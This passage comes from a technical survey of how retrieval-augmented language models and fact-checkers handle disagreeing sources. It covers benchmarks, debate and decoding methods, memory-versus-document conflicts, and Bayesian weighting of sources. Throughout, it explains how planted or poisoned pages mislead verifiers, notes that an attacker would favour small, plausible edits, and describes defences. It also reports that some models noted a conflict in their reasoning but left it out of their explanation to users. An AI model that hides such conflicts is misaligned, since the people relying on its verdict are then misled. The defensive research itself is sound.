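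Gemini 2.5 Flash named the type of conflict correctly 65 percent of the time, the best result among five models. The researchers also checked whether a model's answer took the appropriate form, such as a neutral summary for a contested question. The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning gave an answer in the appropriate form. The middle column gives the results when the model first guessed the type of conflict, and the last column gives the results when the researchers supplied it.

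| Type of query | Ordinary prompt | Model guesses the type first | Model is given the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Several compatible answers | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated or false source | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model handled contested questions badly, usually because it gave only one side or strongly favoured one. On questions with a single answer, it tended to hedge where the sources gave no reason to. Guessing the type first doubled the score on contested questions and slightly lowered it where there was no conflict. A verifier told to look for disputes may therefore report some that don't exist.

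Later models have narrowed the gap. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 406 of the queries in October 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the type of conflict correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same queries. Supplying the correct type raised the share of appropriate answers from 88 to 95 percent, a smaller gain than the 24-point average in the original study by Cattan and colleagues. With a guessed type, the share rose to 92 percent according to one AI judge, but a second judge found no improvement.

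A single false source remains hard to spot. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries on which all the pages agreed and changed one page for each query to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 52 percent of the cases as misinformation. It detected a conflict but gave the wrong reason for it in 20 percent, and classified the sources as agreeing in the other 28 percent.

### Several kinds of conflict at once

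Each query in CONFLICTS has one type of conflict, but a real search may return several types together. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs to test such mixtures in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. One of its 500 questions asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third gives a false date of 1998. A good answer gives the first two dates, explains which man each belongs to, and leaves out the third. The researchers made the false documents by swapping names or figures in genuine ones, so RAMDocs combines natural ambiguity with artificial errors.

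An answer counts only if it contains every correct response and no false one. Given all the documents together, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6 percent, GPT-4o-mini 25.0 percent and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6 percent.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues also proposed MADAM-RAG, a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer. Each copy answers using only one document. Another copy, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a joint answer with reasons. The other copies read it and may revise their own answers. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds. Separating the documents is meant to protect a correct answer that appears in only one of them. If three documents describe the basketball player and one describes the professor, a model that reads all four together tends to leave out the professor.

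With Llama 3.3 70B, the method added 15.8 points on a benchmark that contains only false information and 4.0 points on one that contains only ambiguity. On RAMDocs, it added 1.8 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 3.0 and 5.8 points with the other two models. Picking the one true answer or listing every answer is easier than deciding which of the two a question calls for.

Simpler methods may give much of the same benefit. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had five open models rate each document's relevance from 0 to 5 and then answer from the five best. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 70 to 76 percent on the CONFLICTS questions with a single answer, and from 21.6 to 22.8 percent on RAMDocs. Rating the documents three times, or adding separate checks for consistency and conflict, did not reliably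 raise accuracy further. Lee and colleagues did not test a full debate like MADAM-RAG, so the two approaches still lack a direct comparison. They also found that RAMDocs lists a correct document first for 476 of its 500 questions, which favours any system that prefers documents near the top of the list.

Results on tidy test documents may not carry over to ordinary prose. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tests a debate method on Chinese and English evidence derived from RAMDocs. Accuracy was 97 percent when the evidence followed fixed templates but 30 percent when it was reworded in more natural language, which was worse than asking the model once. The method failed at the first step, extracting an answer from each document. The test used only one small model. A different problem appears in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026), which includes tests on RAMDocs with newer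 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that judged a whole set of passages at once tended to throw out too many, while locating the conflicts step by step preserved more of the useful evidence.

### ConflictScore

Most measures of factual accuracy count a statement as supported if any retrieved document backs it, even when another document contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, designed a measure that counts both. A language model first splits an answer into short factual claims. It then compares every claim with every document and labels each pair as support, contradiction or irrelevant. For claim *i*, let $D_i^+$ be the documents that support it and $D_i^-$ those that contradict it. The claim is in conflict if neither set is empty. The first score, CS-C, is the share of the answer's claims that are in conflict. The second, CS-R, averages how one-sided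 the opposition is over the *n* claims:

$$\text{CS-R}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

Lower values are better for both measures. In one example, the search engine Perplexity answered that everyone should get vaccinated, after retrieving two documents that agreed and two that described exceptions. That claim is in conflict, with a ratio of 2/4. If the answer had recommended vaccination except for people with certain medical conditions, the ratio would have been 0, because a document counts as support if it backs any part of a claim, and all four would have done so. An answer therefore scores better when it includes the qualification needed to match its sources.

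On 2,293 test cases from earlier datasets, the method with Gemini 3.5 Flash was 93 percent accurate at deciding whether a claim was in conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues examined 50 of the errors by hand and found that the dataset's label was wrong in 28 of them, for instance because the reference answer had gone out of date.

Three models then wrote short reports from documents that disagreed on contested topics. About half of the claims in the reports were in conflict, and detailed instructions to attribute statements and point out disagreements hardly helped. Compared with a plain prompt, these instructions changed the share from 51 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 54 to 56 percent for Qwen3 32B. The shares may be high partly because of a flaw in the measure. The method can split a sentence that fairly reports two opposing views into two claims and count each as in conflict,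 so a balanced report can get a poor score.

Models answered more accurately when the researchers told them about the conflicts in their answers and let them try again. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on common misconceptions, with ten web pages per question, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 84.2 to 85.2 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of Gemini's gain came from general advice to weigh the evidence carefully, which raised its accuracy to 86.8 percent without any conflict scores. On the 221 questions where the method found a conflict in Gemini's first answer, the second attempt corrected 37 wrong answers and changed 5 right ones to wrong ones.

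One of the answers that a model changed from right to wrong was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model first chose the benchmark's correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. On the second attempt it switched to the wrong answer, citing several authoritative-looking pages that described chewing itself as an offence. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so a mistake that many pages repeat looks like strong evidence. Having a model rate the pages' trustworthiness first raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy only from 85.0 to 85.2 percent.

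## When the model's memory and the documents disagree

A verifier's documents sometimes contradict its parametric memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an example from football. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final will name Argentina as the men's champions, but a report of that final says that Spain beat them. Here the document is right. A planted page saying that Argentina lost the 2022 final would contradict the model's memory in the same way, but the memory would be right.

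A model shouldn't always favor its documents or always favor its memory, because the documents include the planted page and its memory has no record of who won in 2026.

### The case for each policy

The best argument for following documents is that the model's memory is often wrong or lacks the answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 1,294 questions across six subjects. The model answered 47 percent correctly from memory and 94 percent when given a document that contained the answer. Readers can also check a verdict that is based on documents.

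A model that ignores its documents can't keep up with change. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had three small Llama 3 models write Python code, then told them that a function or operator in that code was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it. Most of the time, the models kept using it.

The best argument for relying on memory is that an attacker can publish a false page in minutes but can't change what a trained model has learned. A well-known fact also appears in many training documents, while one person may have written all five top-ranked passages. Memory may be why some verdicts in the GPE experiment stayed correct when every document was false.

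### How researchers measure a conflict

Most experiments follow steps that Bae and colleagues set out formally. Researchers ask the model a question without documents and record its answer, which shows what the model has in memory. They then write a text that contradicts this answer and ask the question again with the text provided. The new answer may match the first answer, the text, or neither. The first answer is not always correct, so a model that repeats it may be wrong.

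Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised the outcome as a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it switches to the text's answer. If a model keeps its answer on 30 of 100 questions, switches on 50 and gives a third answer on 20, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. The ratio leaves out these third answers, which are usually wrong.

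### From stubborn models to gullible ones

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names. They edited one passage so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

They tested T5, a family of language models that they had trained to answer questions from a passage. A version trained on Google queries seldom gave the new answer more than half the time. It kept the memorised answer for up to 20 percent of questions, while a version trained on news kept it for up to 75 percent. On questions from the training set, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Giving models more passages to read reduced memorisation but didn't eliminate it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge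 Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2 to 15 percent memorisation remained in models that read many passages, even after every passage had been altered.

Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a fault and corrected it by adding passages with swapped names to the training data, which cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. This works well when a model's memory is out of date, but it would probably make the model easier to poison, because it rewards the model for accepting whatever name the passage contains.

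Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that the same models could keep their own answer or accept a false one, depending on how the false text was written. Swapping names produced clumsy evidence, such as a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington. When the researchers had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting a false answer, models usually switched to that answer. One such passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website.

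To establish what was in each model's memory, Xie and colleagues had the model write a passage supporting its own answer, and dropped the question if the model changed its answer after reading that passage. They then mixed these passages with false or contrary ones. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Passages that agree with memory | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
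|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 50.3% | 30.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 91.0% | 86.2% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

In the top two rows, two passages contradict the model's memory. Adding one passage that supports the memory raised GPT-4's ratio from 9 to 50 percent, so a single genuine document can make a model much more likely to keep a correct memory.

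Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It was strongest for popular subjects, where GPT-4 kept its own answer about 80 percent of the time. Some of this is reasonable, since prior knowledge can help a model choose between two documents that otherwise look equally good. But GPT-4 had answered 49 percent of the PopQA questions wrongly without documents, so it often kept a wrong answer. The order of the passages also affected the results, although it should not have. PaLM 2's ratio was 39 percent when the passage that agreed with memory came first and 72 percent when it came second.

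### The effect of confidence and distance

Wu, Wu and Zou measured how a model's choice of source is affected by its confidence in its own answer and by how far the document departs from that answer. They altered documents to varying degrees, multiplying figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that dose. When the document gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, which avoided the absurd dose but was still wrong.

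Across the whole test, the further a document departed from a model's own answer, the less likely the model was to follow it. An attacker who knows this will make a small, plausible change, like those in the most damaging GPE documents. A model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the words of the answer it gave without a document, had a weaker effect. A 10-point rise in this probability lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

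When the model's memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31 percent. When the document was right and memory wrong, both followed it 90 percent of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling the two cases apart, rather than less likely to follow documents in general. Both models date from 2024.

These results suggested a simple correction. The model answers once without the document and once with it, and the system keeps the answer the model was more confident in. Nearly all document-based answers have a high probability, so the researchers ranked each answer against others of the same kind and compared the ranks instead of the raw probabilities. For instance, the system chooses an answer in the top tenth of those from memory over a document-based answer in the middle of its group.

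GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62 to 75 percent. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30 to 11 percent of answers, while errors from keeping a wrong memory rose from 2 to 9 percent. These scores give equal weight to conflicts in which memory is right and conflicts in which the document is right. In practice the mix may be very different. Calculated separately for each kind of conflict, the correction prevented about 39 errors per 100 when memory was right and added about 13 per 100 when the document was right. If *w* is the share of conflicts in which memory is right, the correction helps only when

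$$0.39\,w>0.13\,(1-w)$$

or when *w* is above about a quarter. A search that returns mostly honest, up-to-date pages could easily fall below that.

### Three regimes

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that studies in which models stick to their memory seem to contradict studies in which models accept the document because the two set up different situations, or regimes. If a model sees one document and then answers, the quality of the document matters most. If the model has already stated its own answer before it sees the document, how well it knows the fact matters most. If the instructions name the source to use, the instructions matter most.

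Jeripity Venkata tested this on five models with 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. The test used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone, well-known subject | After stating its own answer, obscure subject | After stating its own answer, well-known subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
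|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer every time.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also found that the task determines which source a model should use and how much a conflict hurts performance. They put the same conflicting facts into five tasks: copying a sentence from a passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, reporting both views, and answering from two passages that disagree. Conflict made little difference to copying but lowered performance on the other four.

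GPT-5.2 had trouble following instructions to answer only from memory or only from a supplied passage. When told to use only its memory, it scored 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7 percent with a plausible passage that disagreed, and 71.8 percent with an implausible passage, such as one that blamed a dance party for the grooves on a moon of Mars. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its memory. The questions came from datasets that accept more than one answer, so an answer from the wrong source broke the instructions but was not necessarily a factual error.

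### Explanation or relabelling?

The strongest evidence for the regimes comes from the test in which models stated their own answer first. It used the same questions and false sentences as the test with the document alone, and changed only the conversation around them. Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted the document more often when they had answered first, mainly on well-known subjects, as the framework predicts. The prediction nearly failed for Gemini, which followed the document almost every time. Llama was also an exception, because it resisted documents about well-known subjects even when it had not stated an answer.

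The framework does less to explain the contradiction it was meant to resolve. Longpre and Xie both gave models a single false document, so their studies fall in the same regime, and Jeripity Venkata attributes their different results to the quality of the text. Xie and colleagues had already given that explanation and tested both kinds of text on the same models, while Jeripity Venkata did not vary text quality. For another supposed contradiction, Jeripity Venkata's paper cites a study under Isabelle Augenstein's name but gives the identifier of Xie's paper, so it may be comparing a study with itself.

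Fouilhé and colleagues provide better evidence about the quality of the text. They tested 31 models, most of them small, and replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words). This raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 points. Length may explain some of the effect. In the larger Pythia models, placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question had about the same effect as a fluent false passage. In other model families, it often had the opposite effect.

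Their results also vary widely within one regime. Changing only the wording of the question, for instance by starting it with "Of course", shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by up to 95 points, which is as large as any effect Jeripity Venkata found by changing the regime. Most models kept to their remembered answers more often when the subject was well known, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not.

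The third regime is little more than the observation that models tend to follow instructions, but its exceptions are more informative. DeepSeek followed the false sentence 71 percent of the time after being told to use its own knowledge, and GPT-5.2 did badly at the same task when the false passages were plausible. A warning to distrust documents is therefore unlikely to be enough against well-written false ones.

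The regimes are still a useful checklist for reading these studies, and they show why fact-checkers are vulnerable to bad documents. A typical verifier reads its documents without first giving its own verdict, and it is instructed to judge from the evidence. Both conditions make it more likely to follow the documents over its memory.

### Inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it relies on memory or documents. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small components that move information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is processing. Some studies sorted heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", which suggested that developers could make a model use one source by switching off the heads associated with the other.

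Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can have opposite effects with different kinds of false text. They took the four heads in the small model Gemma 2B that had the largest effect when a false statement only swapped a name. Two of the four had the opposite effect when the model was given a fluent false passage. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the document's answer by 13 points with the swapped name and lowered it by 17 points with the fluent passage.

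The effects of changing individual heads also did not add up. When the model was given a fluent false passage, the probability of the correct answer was 0.03. Changing the best head raised it to 0.12 and changing three raised it to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong therefore selected only heads that had a consistent effect across several kinds of conflict. They ran the model twice, recording the output of those heads in the first run and adding a scaled copy of it in the second. The method worked well on six small models, but somebody must still decide whether to push the model towards its memory or the document.

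There may be other ways to control which source a model uses. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that in models trained to use either source, adjusting a single direction in one layer shifts them from one to the other. Bae and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state which source an answer came from. When they trained it on factual questions and tested it on code, it was right up to 81 percent of the time at the best layer of the largest model, but close to chance at most layers. Neither method shows which source is correct.

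### Changing and disputed facts

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote by Augenstein (2026), describes results on DynamicQA, her group's dataset of static facts, facts that change over time, and disputed facts whose answer depends on the point of view. Altered documents persuaded models more easily about static facts than about changing or disputed ones. This is the reverse of the ideal, in which a model would hold on to facts that never change and update the ones that do. How often a fact changes predicted persuasion better than the fact's popularity did.

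This is bad for fact-checking, because models are easiest to mislead where their memory is most reliable and hardest to correct where it is most likely to be out of date. The pattern may not hold everywhere. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a rough measure of change and found it had no effect, though the PopQA questions are mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

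Augenstein also warns that synthetic tests exaggerate the problem. Her group collected real web evidence for claims and found that it conflicted with models' memory less often than the evidence in synthetic datasets, and that models rejected their documents less often too. When conflicts did occur in claim verification, they often pushed models towards the document.

### Contrastive decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token and normally picking one of the highest. Contrastive decoding changes these scores by comparing two runs of the model. In context-aware decoding, an early version for retrieval, only one run includes the documents. The method favours tokens whose scores rise when the documents are present, which makes the model rely less on memory. That helps if memory is outdated, but it doesn't separate good documents from bad ones.

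Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare documents with each other instead. Their method has five steps.

1. The model reads each document separately and answers yes or no to whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, is the document's first confidence score, $q_i$.
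2. At each step of the answer, the model scores the possible next tokens once with all the documents and once with each document alone.
3. For each document, the system measures how clearly the scores favour one token over the others. This gives a second confidence score, $c_{i,t}$, which changes from token to token.
4. The system adds the two scores and finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals. The gap between these totals, capped at 1, is $\epsilon_t$.
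5. It then adjusts the scores from the full set of documents:

$$z_t=z_t^{\text{full}}+\epsilon_t\,(z_t^{+}-z_t^{-})$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the token scores from the documents with the highest and lowest totals. Suppose a question asks by what percentage a shop cut its food waste, and the correct answer is 8. With all the documents, the model might score "8" at 2.0 and "5" at 2.2, so it would answer 5. If "8" and "5" score 3.0 and 1.0 with the best document and 1.0 and 2.5 with the worst, and the gap is 0.6, then "8" rises to 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 3.2 and "5" falls to 2.2 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3, so the model answers 8 instead.

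Li, Khondaker and colleagues tested the method on 568 questions about invented companies, so the model could not answer from memory. Each question had one correct document among others that were false, outdated or irrelevant. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary decoding, 5 documents | New method, 5 documents | Ordinary decoding, 10 documents | New method, 10 documents |
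|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

Context-aware decoding did about as well as ordinary decoding. The new method did better than both, but still got about four in five answers wrong at best. The test was hard partly because it withheld the documents' dates unless the text mentioned them. On four standard sets of questions, where documents seldom conflict, the new method's gains were often less than a point.

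Most of the improvement came from the yes-or-no question in the first step. Without it, the smallest model lost 6.3 points with five documents, while dropping the token-level score made almost no difference. The question checks whether a document contains an answer but not whether that answer is true, which makes it weak against deliberate poisoning, because attackers write their passages to contain an answer. The false documents in this test also included hedges such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard", which an attacker would leave out. The method takes a lot of compute because it needs an extra run for every document at each step, and it is unsuitable for many commercial models because it needs access to token scores.

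### When memory is a usable check

A verifier could at least report that its documents contradict what it remembers, but current models often don't. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used only questions that every model could reliably answer without documents. On the paper's own questions in psychology, economics and health, the models chose the document's answer most of the time. Across these and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

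Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model accepted the false answer without comment. Gemini and two open models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. A published justification may therefore not show that the model would have given a different verdict without the documents.

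A more dependable way to find out is to run the verifier again without documents and compare the two verdicts. Relying on it to fall back on memory by itself doesn't work well. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT only irrelevant passages, it repeated its answer from memory less than 10 percent of the time and usually said it was uncertain.

The comparison is useful only if the model's memory is likely to be right, which depends heavily on the subject. The next table shows GPT-4o's results in ClashEval, where confidence is again the average probability of the words in its answer.

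| Subject | Correct from memory | Average confidence | Correct with the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from March 2024 | 8.8% | 46.9% | 97.1% |
| Names from Wikipedia | 44.5% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| Years from Wikipedia | 54.0% | 77.3% | 99.0% |
| Places from Wikipedia | 57.5% | 87.7% | 92.5% |
| Drug doses | 57.8% | 81.8% | 86.3% |
| Olympic records | 62.8% | 49.8% | 92.1% |

GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to how accurate it was on different subjects. Its confidence was much higher for names than for Olympic records, but its accuracy was lower. A rule that used the model's memory whenever its confidence exceeded a fixed level would therefore use memory for the wrong subjects.

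Newer models recall more, but none can recall events after its training. Memory is also weak on obscure facts, which in this test often come from random Wikipedia articles, and on recent changes, such as the medical reversals in the stale-document study. Even a famous fact can be a bad one to check from memory if it changes, as the football example shows.

The model's memory is most useful for facts that are both well known and stable, such as the capital of France or the year a war began. If the documents contradict memory on such a fact, the verifier has good reason to search again or refer the claim to a person. It shouldn't just replace the verdict with the model's remembered answer, since the model may be wrong or may have confused a detail. This check takes little effort, but it offers little protection on claims that the model can't settle from memory or genuine evidence, which is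 where the planted passages in ADMIT worked best.

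## How to weigh disagreeing sources

When a verifier can't settle a claim from memory, it has to choose between documents that disagree. A careful source should carry more weight than a careless one, and a copy should carry very little, so counting the documents on each side is a poor method. Probability theory gives a rule for setting these weights.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose that *n* sources each report whether a claim is true (*T*) or false (*F*), and write $r_i$ for the report of source *i*. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the claim is true after reading the reports equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more probable the reports are if the claim is true than if it is false:

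$$\frac{P(T\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(F\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(r_1,\dots,r_n\mid T)}{P(r_1,\dots,r_n\mid F)}$$

The sources are independent if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one source's report gives no clue to what another will say. The probability of all the reports is then the product of their separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

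$$\ln\frac{P(T\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(F\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}=\ln\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(r_i\mid T)}{P(r_i\mid F)}$$

The posterior log-odds that a claim is true equal the prior log-odds plus the sum of the sources' weights, where each weight is the source's log likelihood ratio. A source that is right with probability *a* has a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) if it supports the claim and −ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) if it contradicts the claim. A source that is right half the time has a weight of 0.

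Suppose a claim has even prior odds, so its log odds start at 0. One source that is right 95 percent of the time supports the claim, which adds ln 19, or 2.94. Five sources that are each right 70 percent of the time contradict it. If the five are independent, each subtracts 0.85, and the total is about −1.3, so the claim is probably false. If all five copied the same source, they count as one, and the total is about 2.1, so the claim is probably true.

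| How the five sources are related | Their combined weight | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | −4.24 | 22% |
| Four copy the first 80% of the time and otherwise check for themselves | −1.20 | 85% |
| Four always copy the first | −0.85 | 89% |

The five sources outweigh the better one if they are independent, and four would have been enough. If they all copy one origin, they count as one source. The middle row is close to full copying because a partial copier repeats the original's "false" 94 percent of the time if the claim is false and 86 percent of the time if it is true. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence. Source dependence, the degree to which documents repeat one origin, can thus matter more than the number of documents.

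The rule also explains why a planted document should carry no weight. Someone who wants a checker to refute the claim about Nigeria's cities will publish a made-up census bulletin whether the true urban share is 52 percent or 35. The bulletin is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Five such bulletins still add up to 0. Some honest documents should also carry no weight, such as a press release from a company that would praise its product whatever the trials found.

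A verifier usually can't tell which pages somebody planted, but even a slight suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that one person planted all five pages in the example and would have done so regardless of the truth. Their combined likelihood ratio in favour of "false" is then

$$\frac{0.01+0.99\times 0.7^5}{0.01+0.99\times 0.3^5}\approx 14$$

compared with 69 for five sources that are certainly honest and independent. The probability that the claim is true rises from 22 to 57 percent. With a 10 percent chance of planting it reaches 89 percent, the same as if all five had copied one origin. Five mediocre sources working separately would all say "false" only 17 percent of the time even if that were correct, whereas pages by one attacker always agree. Unanimity among such sources is itself a reason for suspicion.

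### Learning which sources are reliable

The example takes the figures of 95 and 70 percent as given, but a real verifier seldom has such figures. It could get them by checking a source's past statements, but only if it knew which were true. Truth discovery methods estimate the figures and the true answers together, using a large table of which source gave which answer to which question.

1. Give every source the same starting reliability, such as 80 percent.
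2. For each question, use the reliability of the sources behind each answer to calculate how probable that answer is.
3. Reset each source's reliability to the average probability of its answers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

TruthFinder, by Yin and colleagues, was an early method of this kind. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) reports that it calculated an answer's probability as the chance that at least one of its supporters was right, and ignored the sources that disagreed. In the example above, that would make "false" 99.8 percent likely and "true" 95 percent likely. Yin and colleagues knew that their scores were too high and reduced them with a damping factor, but they used the same factor for every source, whether or not it had copied.

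Dong and colleagues instead add up weights, as the log-odds rule does. The weight of a source with accuracy *A* is

$$\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. For a claim that is either true or false, *n* is 1 and this is the rule above. For a question with 100 possible wrong answers, such as a date, the weight of a 70 percent source rises from 0.85 to 5.45 and that of a 95 percent source from 2.94 to 7.55. Two of the weaker sources can now outvote the stronger one, because two people working separately rarely make the same mistake about a date. Agreement on a specific detail is strong evidence if the sources are independent, and nearly worthless if one copied the other.

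The procedure's weakness is that it is circular. A source counts as reliable if its answers are right, but which answers count as right depends on which sources are considered reliable. A group of sources that agree with each other can therefore dominate the calculation. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about everyone. Source 3 is mostly wrong, and Sources 4 and 5 copy from it, with Source 5 adding another error. The table compares each source's true accuracy with two estimates. The second row, calculated from their data, shows how accurate each source looks if the majority answer always counts as right.

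| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Agreement with the majority | 40% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Final estimate with copy detection | 97% | 61% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

After one majority vote, the only source that was right about everything scores lower than all three members of the copying group. If these scores become the weights for the next round, the group wins by a larger margin. TruthFinder accepted every answer that Source 3 gave. An attacker with several websites can create the same situation on purpose, and the method will then rate those websites as the most reliable.

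### Catching copiers by their mistakes

The last row of the table comes from a method that checks for copying before it counts votes. It relies mainly on shared errors, because independent sources seldom give the same wrong answer, though they often agree on the right one, since there is only one. For their real-world test, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources err on 20 percent of questions, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that copiers copy 80 percent of the time. Under those assumptions, one shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 400, while one shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. A question on which the sources differ divides the odds by five.

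The method then discounts each source's vote by the chance that it copied. In one example, three sources agree and each pair has a 40 percent chance of being dependent, so together they count as about 2.1 votes. The method has to check for copying starting in the first round, because copied answers no longer look like errors once they have won a vote.

Dong and colleagues tested ways of weighing sources on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops. The task was to find each book's authors, and they checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote was right for 71 percent of them. Estimating each shop's accuracy raised this to 79 percent, detecting copying to 83 percent, and doing both to 87 percent. Another method, TruthFinder, also scored 83 percent, but it did no better than the majority vote unless it counted similar author lists as partial agreement. A vote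 among the ten shops that others copied most was right for only 58 percent of the books.

They also simulated attacks on 25 sources, five of them independent. The false sources all gave the same wrong answer. When the false sources copied all their other answers from one leader, 1,000 of them could not overturn a single true answer. But when the leader's other answers were all correct and the rest followed it only 80 percent of the time, four false sources could overturn one answer, although overturning five took more than 700. A group can therefore build a good record on other questions and use it to get one false answer accepted.

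Copy detection also needs a record of what each source has said. In the bookshop data, Dong and colleagues checked the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common for dependence and found it in 508. A verifier that reads five pages about one claim may have no other statements by the same sites. It can still look for signs of copying within those pages, since two that share an unusual mistake or an odd quotation probably share an origin.

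### Starting from known facts

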